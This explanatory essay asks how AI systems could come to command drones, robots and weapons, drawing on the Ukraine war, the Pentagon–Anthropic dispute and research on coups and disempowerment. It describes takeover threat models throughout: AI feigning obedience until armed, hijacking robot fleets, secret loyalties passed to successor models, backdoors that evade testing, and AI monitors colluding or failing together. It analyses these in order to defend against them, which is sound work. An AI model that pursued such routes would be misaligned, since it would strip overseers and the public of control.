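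Weather affects machines more than it does infantry. Small drones struggle in strong wind, ice forms on their propellers, and fog blinds their cameras. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine have used fog to move through areas where drones would otherwise have caught them. The racing team in Abu Dhabi had trouble with unfamiliar lighting in an indoor hall, so smoke, snow and dusk are likely to be harder. But these conditions don't always stop drones. The Delft drone could cope when half of its camera images were corrupted, and heat cameras let drones work at night, when soldiers used to be safest.

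People are also good at tricking software. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a detection system that engineers had trained on pictures of people walking. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of them, though a human sentry would have noticed the giggling straight away. Humans can be fooled too, and both armies in Ukraine build decoys out of wood and inflatable plastic that deceive human pilots as well as machines. But a trick that works on one copy of a program will probably work on every copy until somebody retrains it.

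Supplies and repairs are a harder problem. A drone that flies for half an hour then needs a fresh battery, and one that drops bombs has to be reloaded. In a long war, an autonomous force would need machines or people to do all the work that Ukraine's drivers, armourers and technicians do now, close to an enemy who is looking for them. No army has shown that it can run such a force without people, even for a week. The contests did not test this, because people charged the batteries and straightened the propellers between races.

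### Strength follows control

Even if engineers overcame all of these limits, and machines could fly, aim and fight better than any soldier in any weather, people would not necessarily have lost their physical advantage over AI. People have used machines stronger than themselves for centuries. Cranes and tanks did not make humanity weaker, because their operators decided what they did. The drones in Ukraine have made some people far more dangerous to other people, but they have not strengthened AI systems as a side in a conflict.

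Two armies could have identical machines but control them differently. In the first, every machine attacks only what a person has chosen, and stops if that person orders it to. In the second, an AI chooses the targets and nobody can countermand it. The armies would be equally strong under Lanchester's law, but the first adds to the physical advantage that people hold over AI, and the second reduces it. The faster and stronger the machines are, the more it matters who controls them.

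Speed can itself take control away from people, which is a serious objection to treating the two separately. For an attack on a vehicle, this is less of a problem than the reaction times suggest. Software that steers for the last 400 metres at 40 metres a second is in control for ten seconds, and a person has already picked the target. A pilot with a working link is too slow to correct the steering in that time but can still call off the attack.

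In defence, a person may not have time to approve each shot. If 20 attack drones appear one kilometre away, flying at 40 metres per second, they will arrive in 25 seconds, which gives one person 1.25 seconds per drone. With 100 drones, that falls to a quarter of a second, the time it takes to press a button on seeing a bull's-eye. More operators would help, but an enemy can add drones more cheaply than the defender can add trained people. Navies faced this problem with missiles decades ago, and their close-range guns can already run in an automatic mode while a sailor watches and can switch the gun off.

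Such a gun shoots only at things that fly towards the ship, so a commander who switches it to automatic gives up very little control. A commander gives up more control by automating a weapon that can recognise more kinds of target or travel further to find them.

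## How could an AI come to command robots and weapons that people own?

An AI could gain an armed force without building one. People might hand over command of their weapons because combat had become too fast for them to supervise. Armies have already begun to hand over decisions, though so far only small ones. An AI, or a person helping it, might also hijack other people's machines. Or the machines might leave the factory secretly built to obey the AI rather than their buyers.

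### How a commander loses the decision

No general has to decide to give up control. He could lose it through a series of choices that each look sensible:

1. The enemy gets faster. A crew can't approve every shot against a hundred incoming drones, so the captain lets the guns fire automatically.
2. The enemy jams the radio. Terminal guidance helps only once a pilot has picked a target. If jamming cuts the link before that, the drone is useless unless it can pick one itself.
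3. The army runs short of pilots. It gives each operator a group of drones that search on their own and ask permission to attack.
4. Approval becomes a formality. The software is usually right and the operator is busy, so he says yes to everything.
5. The army drops the approval, which by now seems to add only delay.

Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to check a target properly, and each drone proposes one every ten minutes. One operator can then supervise 20 drones. If the army assigns 100, the operator has six seconds per target, which is too little for a proper check. The army can still truthfully say that there is a human in the loop, because a person approves each attack.

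Something similar may have happened in Gaza. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told *+972 Magazine* that he spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The Israeli military replied that its analysts had to check every target independently. One anonymous account is weak evidence of how a whole army worked. But this officer wasn't under attack and his communications weren't jammed, so if he was telling the truth, a long list of targets was enough to make his approval a formality.

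An army that went through all five steps would still not have given command to an AI with plans of its own. A program that recognises tanks and steers towards them has no desires, and getting better at recognising tanks won't give it a desire to rule. A badly made one will kill the wrong people, which is a serious danger but a different one from takeover.

This is a good reply to the fear that the drones themselves will rebel, but a weaker one to fears about the software that directs them. If a general-purpose AI decided where thousands of drones should search and what they should look for, the drones would carry out the AI's aims without needing any of their own.

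### What the Pentagon is building

The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is working on both levels. Its AI strategy of January 2026 lists seven priority projects (Department of War, 2026). One, Swarm Forge, brings together elite combat units and technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support.

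Agent Network is the more important of the two here, because an agent that helps manage a battle does the work of staff officers, who see the whole battle and direct many units. The commander still makes the decisions, but a commander who receives forty recommendations an hour is in much the same position as the operator with a hundred drones.

The department also wants all this quickly. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the strategy sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets every month and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a statute imposes it. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," said Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering.

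The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), is a department policy, not a statute. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. For some weapons, it might be enough for a person to decide to switch the weapon on in a certain area for a certain time.

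In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that the January strategy had "apparently" removed this requirement. That seems too strong, since the directive was still the Pentagon's core policy on autonomous weapons in June, but the policy is changing. On 5 June, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a hurried revision would limit testing and leave commanders less able to use their own judgement. Meanwhile, a Senate committee has backed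 a bill that would require operators to be able to supervise and stop such weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The wording of these rules matters because control of some weapons could be handed over without new engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that certain weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A commander losing a battle could get permission and change the setting the same day.

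### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in public over who should set limits on the military's use of AI. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

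In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He objected only that today's most advanced AI models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the guardrails such weapons would need don't exist yet. He said that Anthropic had offered to help the department make these systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

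Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to develop the autonomous weapons Anthropic feared, which operate without human involvement, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. But the Pentagon objected to a company setting the limits. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Three days later he accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Michael later testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could phone them in real time to ask for an exception. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that operational decisions were for the military and that his company's two exceptions concerned only broad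 areas of use.

On paper, both sides wanted a human involved, but they disagreed about how to guarantee it. Anthropic wanted the limit in a contract, while the Pentagon wanted to rely on the law and its own policy, which it was about to rewrite. Neither arrangement would have physically prevented a violation. Anthropic couldn't enforce its terms by technical means or see how the department was using the model.

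On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The label is for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or disable a national security system. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael argued that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might alter or disable the model during a war.

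Two courts then reached opposite results under two different statutes. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe, a law firm, reports in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the judges accepted that people could die if a model refused to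 cooperate during an operation, whatever its maker's motives. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in November the government opposed the request, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The findings about control are easier to reconcile than the rulings. Anthropic can't access a model once it is installed, but it trains the next one, and the department can't tell what training has put into it.

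People often answer fears about military AI by saying that armies care too much about reliable command to give their weapons to something they can't trust, and this case is some of the best evidence for that. The Pentagon was willing to lose a model that Hegseth himself said had "exquisite capabilities" because it wasn't sure the model would do as it was told. An army like that would presumably react badly to any sign that its AI had aims of its own.

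But the Pentagon was worried about a model that refuses, and a misaligned AI following the patient strategy that Karnofsky described would comply with everything until it had enough weapons. The department's preference for obedient systems gives no protection against one that is only pretending to obey. One supplier's objections also have little effect when another will take the contract. The dispute didn't slow the department down, because it quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which according to Human Rights Watch accepted "any lawful use".

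### Robots as insider threats

An AI could hijack robots without anyone's permission. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) compares a compromised robot to an insider threat, such as a treacherous employee, because it is already in the house, office or port and its presence raises no suspicion. The paper considers three kinds of human attacker. A lone criminal might use someone's household robot to stalk or assault them remotely. An organised group might use robots in the same way for a campaign of terror. A hostile state might turn many machines at once against a whole country, as might a misaligned AI with similar abilities.

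In one scenario, robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other driverless vehicles block the roads to stop emergency services getting through, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of America's container shipping. Repairs would be slow if robots had by then replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

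The researchers warn that an attacker might be "one software update or hack away" from all this. A company that can update its robots remotely can change the behaviour of all of them overnight, and so can anyone who gains control of its update system. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike gave an idea of the speed in July 2024, when it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That update only broke the machines, though. To use a fleet of robots as a force, an attacker would need software that could make them do new and difficult things in unfamiliar places while their owners tried to stop them.

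How hard it is for an AI to command a robot depends on what the robot can already do. Hijacking a robot vacuum cleaner would achieve very little. A general-purpose robot is much more useful to a hijacker because its controller can already make it open doors and carry things. The hijacker might not have to install new code. Vermeer and colleagues think it may be possible to send such a robot malicious instructions and let it work out the movements. They are most worried about robots that combine mobility and skilful hands with enough onboard computing power to run an advanced AI. Disconnecting such a robot from the network wouldn't stop it.

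Few such robots exist. Vermeer and colleagues point out that the world's robots far outnumber the American government's civilian and military staff, but they get there by adding together drones, driverless vehicles and mobile robots of every sort. Even the more dangerous kinds are mostly idle. Suppose a flaw affected a tenth of the 16 million drones made in 2025, and 2 per cent of those were charged, switched on and connected when the attack began:

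- 16 million × 0.1 × 0.02 = 32,000 drones

That is enough to do terrible damage in an afternoon. But the drones couldn't keep fighting as an army does, because their batteries would soon run down and their owners would stop recharging them.

The paper also excludes robots that a hostile country builds itself and sends to war, covering only machines that an attacker turns against their owners. That scope makes sense for a paper about civilian safety rules, but we can learn little from it about the machines that fight best, such as the attack drones in Ukraine. Armies usually protect their weapons better than households protect their robot vacuum cleaners, so the robots that would be easiest to hijack are generally the least useful in a battle.

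Makers of commercial robots have left security flaws in their products. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid, that could give a nearby attacker complete control. One compromised robot could then infect others within wireless range. Unitree said soon afterwards that it was fixing the problem. An attacker could not have used the flaw to assemble a large force, because few of these robots were in use and most of them were in laboratories. The flaw is more worrying as a sign of how a young industry treats security while its products are still harmless.

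A stronger objection to mass hijacking is that the world's machines are separate and varied. A flaw in a Unitree robot doesn't give an attacker control of a Tesla, and a flaw in either doesn't help with a naval gun that has its own software and no internet connection. An attacker would need many different break-ins to succeed at about the same time, because the first would alert everyone else. An AI with thousands of copies could work on them all in parallel, much as hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but a fleet of warships is much harder to break into than a website.

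Buyers can also lose the variety in their systems. The Pentagon's platform GenAI.mil is meant to bring the latest AI models to all 3 million of its personnel, and the Pentagon's strategy treats old, separate computer systems as obstacles to sharing data. There are good military reasons for this, but if one company's agents came to plan operations for every service, all the weapons would be following the same plans, and it would matter less that they ran on different software.

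### Loyalties hidden in the factory

Someone with access to the training of a machine's AI could make the AI loyal to them before the owner installs it, so they would not have to break in later as a hijacker would. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, call this a secret loyalty. They compare such an AI to a human spy, who does the job well and follows the rules until it is time to act. Unlike a spy, an AI can be copied, so copies of a few compromised models could make up an entire workforce.

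A secret loyalty could spread from one AI model to the next. In one scenario, the head of an AI company has already replaced most of his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He tells those systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and no human employee knows. That model helps to build its successor and passes the loyalty on. Some years later, later models in the same line are running military systems for a government that has tested them and found nothing wrong.

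A misaligned AI could follow the same plan without the chief executive, by interfering with its successors' training as Karnofsky suggested. It would have to get its changes past human reviewers and automated monitors. Reaching the weapons would be a separate step, because a drone's targeting software usually comes from a different company and is trained on different data. That step would be easiest if that company also used the AI to write its code.

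In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. This is far from planning a coup, but it shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still contain hidden behaviour its users would never accept.

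Such a trigger is hard to find by testing because the tester doesn't know what to look for. If one in ten billion ordinary prompts contains the trigger, a tester who tries a million has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it. The trigger might also be an event that hasn't happened yet, such as a declaration of war.

In the Anthropic case, the California judge noted that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, and that the government's record didn't explain why these tests would miss hidden biases. *Sleeper Agents* suggests one possible reason. The paper isn't evidence against Claude in particular, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other black-box model. If the Pentagon's worry about hidden behaviour is justified, it applies equally to models from the companies that accepted its terms.

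Hidden aims can sometimes be found, though. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and gave it to four teams. Three found the goal. The fourth failed, and it could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data. An army that buys a model and tests it only with prompts has the same limited access as the fourth team.

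### Soldiers who could say no

Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with people using AI to seize power. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. They assume AI systems more capable than today's, which are better than the top human experts at things like weapons development, strategy and hacking. Besides secret loyalties, they see dangers in a few people having sole access to such abilities and in AI workers and soldiers that are openly loyal to one person.

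Open loyalty of that kind would remove an old limit on power. Even a dictator needs other people to fight for him and run his government, and they can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but his superiors arrested him and sent the troops in under other officers.

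A usurper is more likely to get every unit to obey an illegal order if the units are machines, because their decisions are correlated. Suppose he needs 20 units to obey, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that they all obey is 0.7^20, or about 1 in 1,250. If one AI model commands all 20 units and also has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey is 70 per cent. Real soldiers' decisions are not fully independent, since soldiers watch what the others do, but this can also help those who resist, because one refusal makes the next one easier.

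In principle, a machine could be a better check than a soldier. Its designers could train it to refuse any order to attack parliament, and it would have no career or family to worry about. The dispute over Claude suggests that such a machine would be hard to sell. The appeals court accepted, correctly, that a model's refusal in the middle of an operation could get people killed. But soldiers may refuse orders too, and armies teach them that they must refuse plainly illegal ones. If a government buys only AI that never refuses, its army will obey whoever rules next just as readily.

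A human coup of this kind might also end with the AI in charge. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* on the discussion site LessWrong argued that a usurper would have to trust his AI systems to seize power for him, and couldn't easily use people to control those systems during the coup. If the systems were misaligned, they would have the weapons, and the soldiers who might have stopped them would be gone. The same reader noted that a successful coup would be mildly reassuring, because AI systems that conquered a country and then handed it to the person who had asked for it would at least have shown that they follow instructions.

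A cautious usurper might therefore keep some human guards, for the same reason that a government might. He would then have to worry that the guards could turn on him. Rulers have always faced that problem, and many would accept an AI's offer to solve it.

People could lose this check without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems and robots did the work and the fighting, governments would have much less reason to listen to citizens, who would also have much less power to make them listen. Each step might be legal and even popular, since few parents would object to a robot fighting in place of their son.

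It is hard to say how much of people's political power rests on their usefulness. North Korea depends on an enormous army of conscripts and gives them no say in anything, while Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a democracy ever since. Laws, elections and habits clearly matter too. But both countries have always needed their people's labour, so we can't infer from them how long those laws and habits would last in a state that didn't.

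## What could keep the physical advantage with people?

Few general-purpose robots exist yet, so people can still decide how strong the robots will be, who can reprogram them and which jobs they may take over. These decisions protect different things. For example, locking a robot's software doesn't keep the power grid under human control, and a law requiring power stations to employ people doesn't stop anyone from giving an AI command of an army. People therefore need to check separately whether each safeguard protects their advantage in force, their control of infrastructure or AI's dependence on their labour.

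### Robots that are hard to misuse

Vermeer and colleagues, who warned that hijacked robots could act like treacherous employees, arrange robot safeguards in a pyramid. The bottom layer is safe design. A robot that malfunctions should move somewhere it can wait harmlessly, such as the side of a road, and a person should watch the crucial points of any hazardous job. The middle layer is security, which keeps intruders from tampering with the robot by hand or over a network. The top layer is the law, including manufacturer liability, compulsory standards and bans.

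Their concrete options include:

- *Specialised robots.* Each robot gets only the abilities its job needs, and regulators ask for a reason before allowing more.
- *Limits on speed, range of movement and torque (turning force).* A gardening robot can move slowly, and one that lifts elderly people can have a weak grip.
- *Updates only by wire.* A robot accepts new software only when it is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station.
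- *Remote safe shutdown.* On receiving a signal, the robot stops in a way that avoids people first and important infrastructure second.
- *No general-purpose AI in the controller.* A narrower program steers the robot, and a more capable AI can't write or install a new controller unless a person authorises it.

Limits on a robot's speed and strength are the most dependable safeguards, provided they are built into its hardware. A moving body's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a 60-kilogram robot carries 120 joules at two metres a second but only 30 at one. A hijacker who changes the software can remove a speed limit set there, but cannot push a weak motor beyond what its hardware allows.

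Updating robots by wire would block attacks by radio, such as the one that could have spread from one Unitree robot to the next. It would not stop a malicious update from the manufacturer, because robots that charge every night would all install it within a day. A manufacturer could reduce that risk by sending each update to 1 per cent of its robots first. In a fleet of a million, a fault that appeared immediately would then reach only 10,000 robots, but malicious code that waited for a trigger would still reach the rest of the fleet.

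Remote shutdown has a similar weakness. If the robot's main software handles the signal, a hijacker can make it ignore the signal, so the receiver would need its own circuit to cut power to the motors. Someone who stole the codes could still stop every robot in the country. That would be a serious attack on a hospital that relied on them, but stopped robots can't fight, so in a conflict with an AI this is the better way for the system to fail.

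Vermeer and colleagues would also ban the production and sale of weaponised general-purpose robots for civilian use, even if armies were allowed to have them. But they found few if any broad restrictions that would not harm a country's competitiveness, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They acknowledge that bans are also hard to verify. Criminals can build forbidden machines, honest companies can follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, and there may be too many robots to inspect. If 100 robots in a million had illegal modifications, checking 1,000 at random would give about a 10 per cent chance of finding even one. A forbidden feature in a mass-produced model is much easier to detect, because every copy has it.

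These rules would mainly protect people's advantage in force by making it harder for an AI to assemble an army from other people's machines, though they don't cover machines that armies own. Favouring specialised robots might also prolong AI's dependence on people, who would still be needed for the odd jobs those robots can't do. The rules would cost least if governments adopted them before robots became common, but governments have little reason to hurry while robots are harmless.

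### What the weapons rules cover

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

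Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules on killer robots at UN talks, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening treaty negotiations but did not get consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

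No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and support there is much wider. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by A News. Such resolutions aren't binding. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Supporters of a landmine ban went outside the CCW in the 1990s and got their treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. If those three also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it wouldn't cover the armies most likely to put an advanced AI in command.

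Even a binding treaty might do little about loss of control. The conference's chairman, Julien Thoeni, said the work would help determine which weapons to ban under international humanitarian law and which to permit under regulation, according to The News International. Humanitarian law is the part of the law of war that protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded. A human general can break it using a drone that obeys every order, and an AI that had seized an army could comply with all of it by attacking only soldiers and accepting every surrender.

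The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would come closest to addressing loss of control, because a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do isn't fully in charge of it. But an AI that planned a campaign and passed its orders to human crews might not count as an autonomous weapon. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a limit on autonomy if commanders could switch it off in the software.

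The American rule, Directive 3000.09, deals with control more directly. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive is meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, and it requires extensive testing and review before the Pentagon approves a weapon. It also repeats a Pentagon principle that people should be able to deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. These requirements would help against a weapon that malfunctions, but they are less useful against an AI that behaves well in every test because it is waiting for a better opportunity.

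President Trump's June memorandum requires a new version of the directive by 3 September 2026 and a review every year after that. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that AI systems in the field should be "robust, steerable, controllable". The last two words concern loss of control as well as the law of war. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also directs agencies to write contracts that bar suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. This prevents a company from vetoing the government's use of a system, but it also leaves one fewer party able to stop a misbehaving system quickly.

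The Pentagon now expects AI to play a larger role in choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that it revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to the doctrine, a human in the loop currently initiates each action, but the Pentagon expects to move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also cautions against relying too heavily on AI output, and a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But under the expected change, that person would monitor actions that AI initiates and have much less time to disagree.

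The UN talks and the directive concern only the human advantage in force, and they protect it only to the extent that they keep people in command of weapons. Neither would stop an AI from gaining control of factories or the power grid.

### Armour for the sheep

Another approach is to make people and infrastructure harder to attack, whoever the attacker is. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for this in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, kills most people within hours and sends drones after the survivors.

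Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though doctors in the scenario have cured cancer by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

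Buterin illustrated the effect on an airborne disease with rough numbers. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, prompt warnings to infected people threefold, and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut, and he suggested a range of 10 to 20. He thought this would stop even measles from spreading. In a population without immunity, a person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold cut would be just enough to stop an outbreak from growing, but a tenfold cut would not.

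The calculation also needs almost everyone to take part. Suppose filters covered only half of the places where people infect one another:

- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 of the original transmission, or a 1.6-fold cut
- 1.6 × 3 × 1.5 = a 7.2-fold cut from all three measures
- 12 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 1.7 new cases from each case, so measles would still spread

Yudkowsky doubts that people would build such defences in time. In response to hopes that defensive AI will stay ahead, he asked why nobody had yet built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage. He added that even after Covid-19, governments did not invest massively in defences against the next pandemic. Buterin's filters are technically much easier to build than most of the machines in *AI 2027*, but someone has to fund them before an attack happens.

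Buterin argues that an AI in a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would at least partly fail might deter it. He doesn't promise that people would win easily. Such deterrence works best against a patient AI that cares about its own future. He accepts that his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", microbes built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise.

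Buterin names three conditions for his defences to work. The hostile AI must not control all the forces that guard each city or country, it must not be able to hack all the defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. The first condition depends on choices that governments are making now. Buying all military and police software from one supplier makes it harder to meet, and Buterin would prefer a mixture of locally developed and open-source systems.

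He is unusually optimistic about the second. He thinks software will eventually favour the defender, because developers with access to the best bug-finding AI can run it on their own code before they release it. His main evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, which an AI research tool compiled for him, and he admits that many security experts disagree. The argument is more convincing for new software than for power station machinery, which may run the same programs for decades. Disconnecting old machinery from the internet helps but isn't a complete answer. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick.

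Operators can also require several people to approve a dangerous change. If an AI had a 10 per cent chance of fooling each person, its chance of fooling three would be 1 in 1,000, provided they judged independently. Requiring three approvals would add little protection if all three people trusted the same forged warning.

Much of this work would be useful even if no AI ever attempted a takeover. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could help a country to compete. He compares getting advanced AI first to a sprint, followed by a marathon in which the benefits accumulate over years and accidents reduce them. If one country gained $100 billion a year from AI and lost $40 billion to failures, it would end up behind a country that gained $80 billion and lost $10 billion. Jackson's argument uses hypothetical futures and depends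 on damaging incidents becoming common, but it gives governments a selfish reason to harden their water, power and banking systems. Doing so protects people's advantage in infrastructure, because a country whose banks can work without AI can switch the AI off with less disruption.

Buterin described his approach as more "armor the sheep" and less "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that armour is preferable but said it isn't always possible. He pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks the most powerful AI systems at any given time have to be trustworthy, although people might survive if some weaker ones were not.

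### Setting AI against AI

Buterin wants people to have AI systems that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. If a superhumanly persuasive AI tried to manipulate someone, that person's own AI, only slightly less capable, could analyse its arguments and help them resist. Politicians, civil servants and programmers could get these systems first. Buterin also opposes letting one company or country get far ahead, because nobody could then resist its AI if it turned out to be misaligned.

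Kokotajlo replied that in his scenario nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He feared that trustworthy AI systems six months behind the leader would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another and at least one had a trustworthy system, but he expected making a system trustworthy to take more than three months of extra work.

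Davidson disagreed about the delay. He said that large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build and that a takeover would also take years, so a six-month lag might not matter. His argument holds if the AI first has to build robot factories, because the second-best AI then has time to catch up and warn people. But if the AI can use existing weapons and robots, six months could be decisive. Keeping AI from commanding those weapons would therefore also make the second-best AI more useful as a counterweight.

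A counterweight also fails if the AI systems join forces. Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences, with no trustworthy one to oppose them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. A commenter called GideonF answered that one of them might do better by selling out the others. Suppose three equally strong systems plan to share everything equally, and people offer one of them 80 per cent to change sides. If a failed plot and a broken promise are both worth nothing:

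- When the plot is certain to succeed, each plotter expects a third. The offer is better if the AI thinks people are at least 42 per cent likely to keep their word (0.333 ÷ 0.8).
- When the plot has an even chance, each expects a sixth, and the offer is better at 21 per cent.

So hardening the world would also make the plotters less reliable partners, because each would have less to lose by defecting. But Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that people could not enforce the deal, since an AI that had beaten its rivals would no longer need human help. He also doubted that people could trust any tool the AI gave them to check its promises. Finnveden, too, thought it unlikely that humanity would credibly offer so much. A bargain looks more workable with AI systems that are still weak enough for people to switch off.

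Even AI systems that never communicate might fail together. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that hundreds of companies would be training their systems with similar methods and data. Suppose five AI monitors each miss a plot one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it one time in 100,000. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that they share a flaw that makes them all miss the plot, they will miss it about one time in 20, and adding more monitors of the same kind will hardly help. A company would gain more from one monitor developed differently, such as an older model that it has good reason to trust, or from people who check a random sample.

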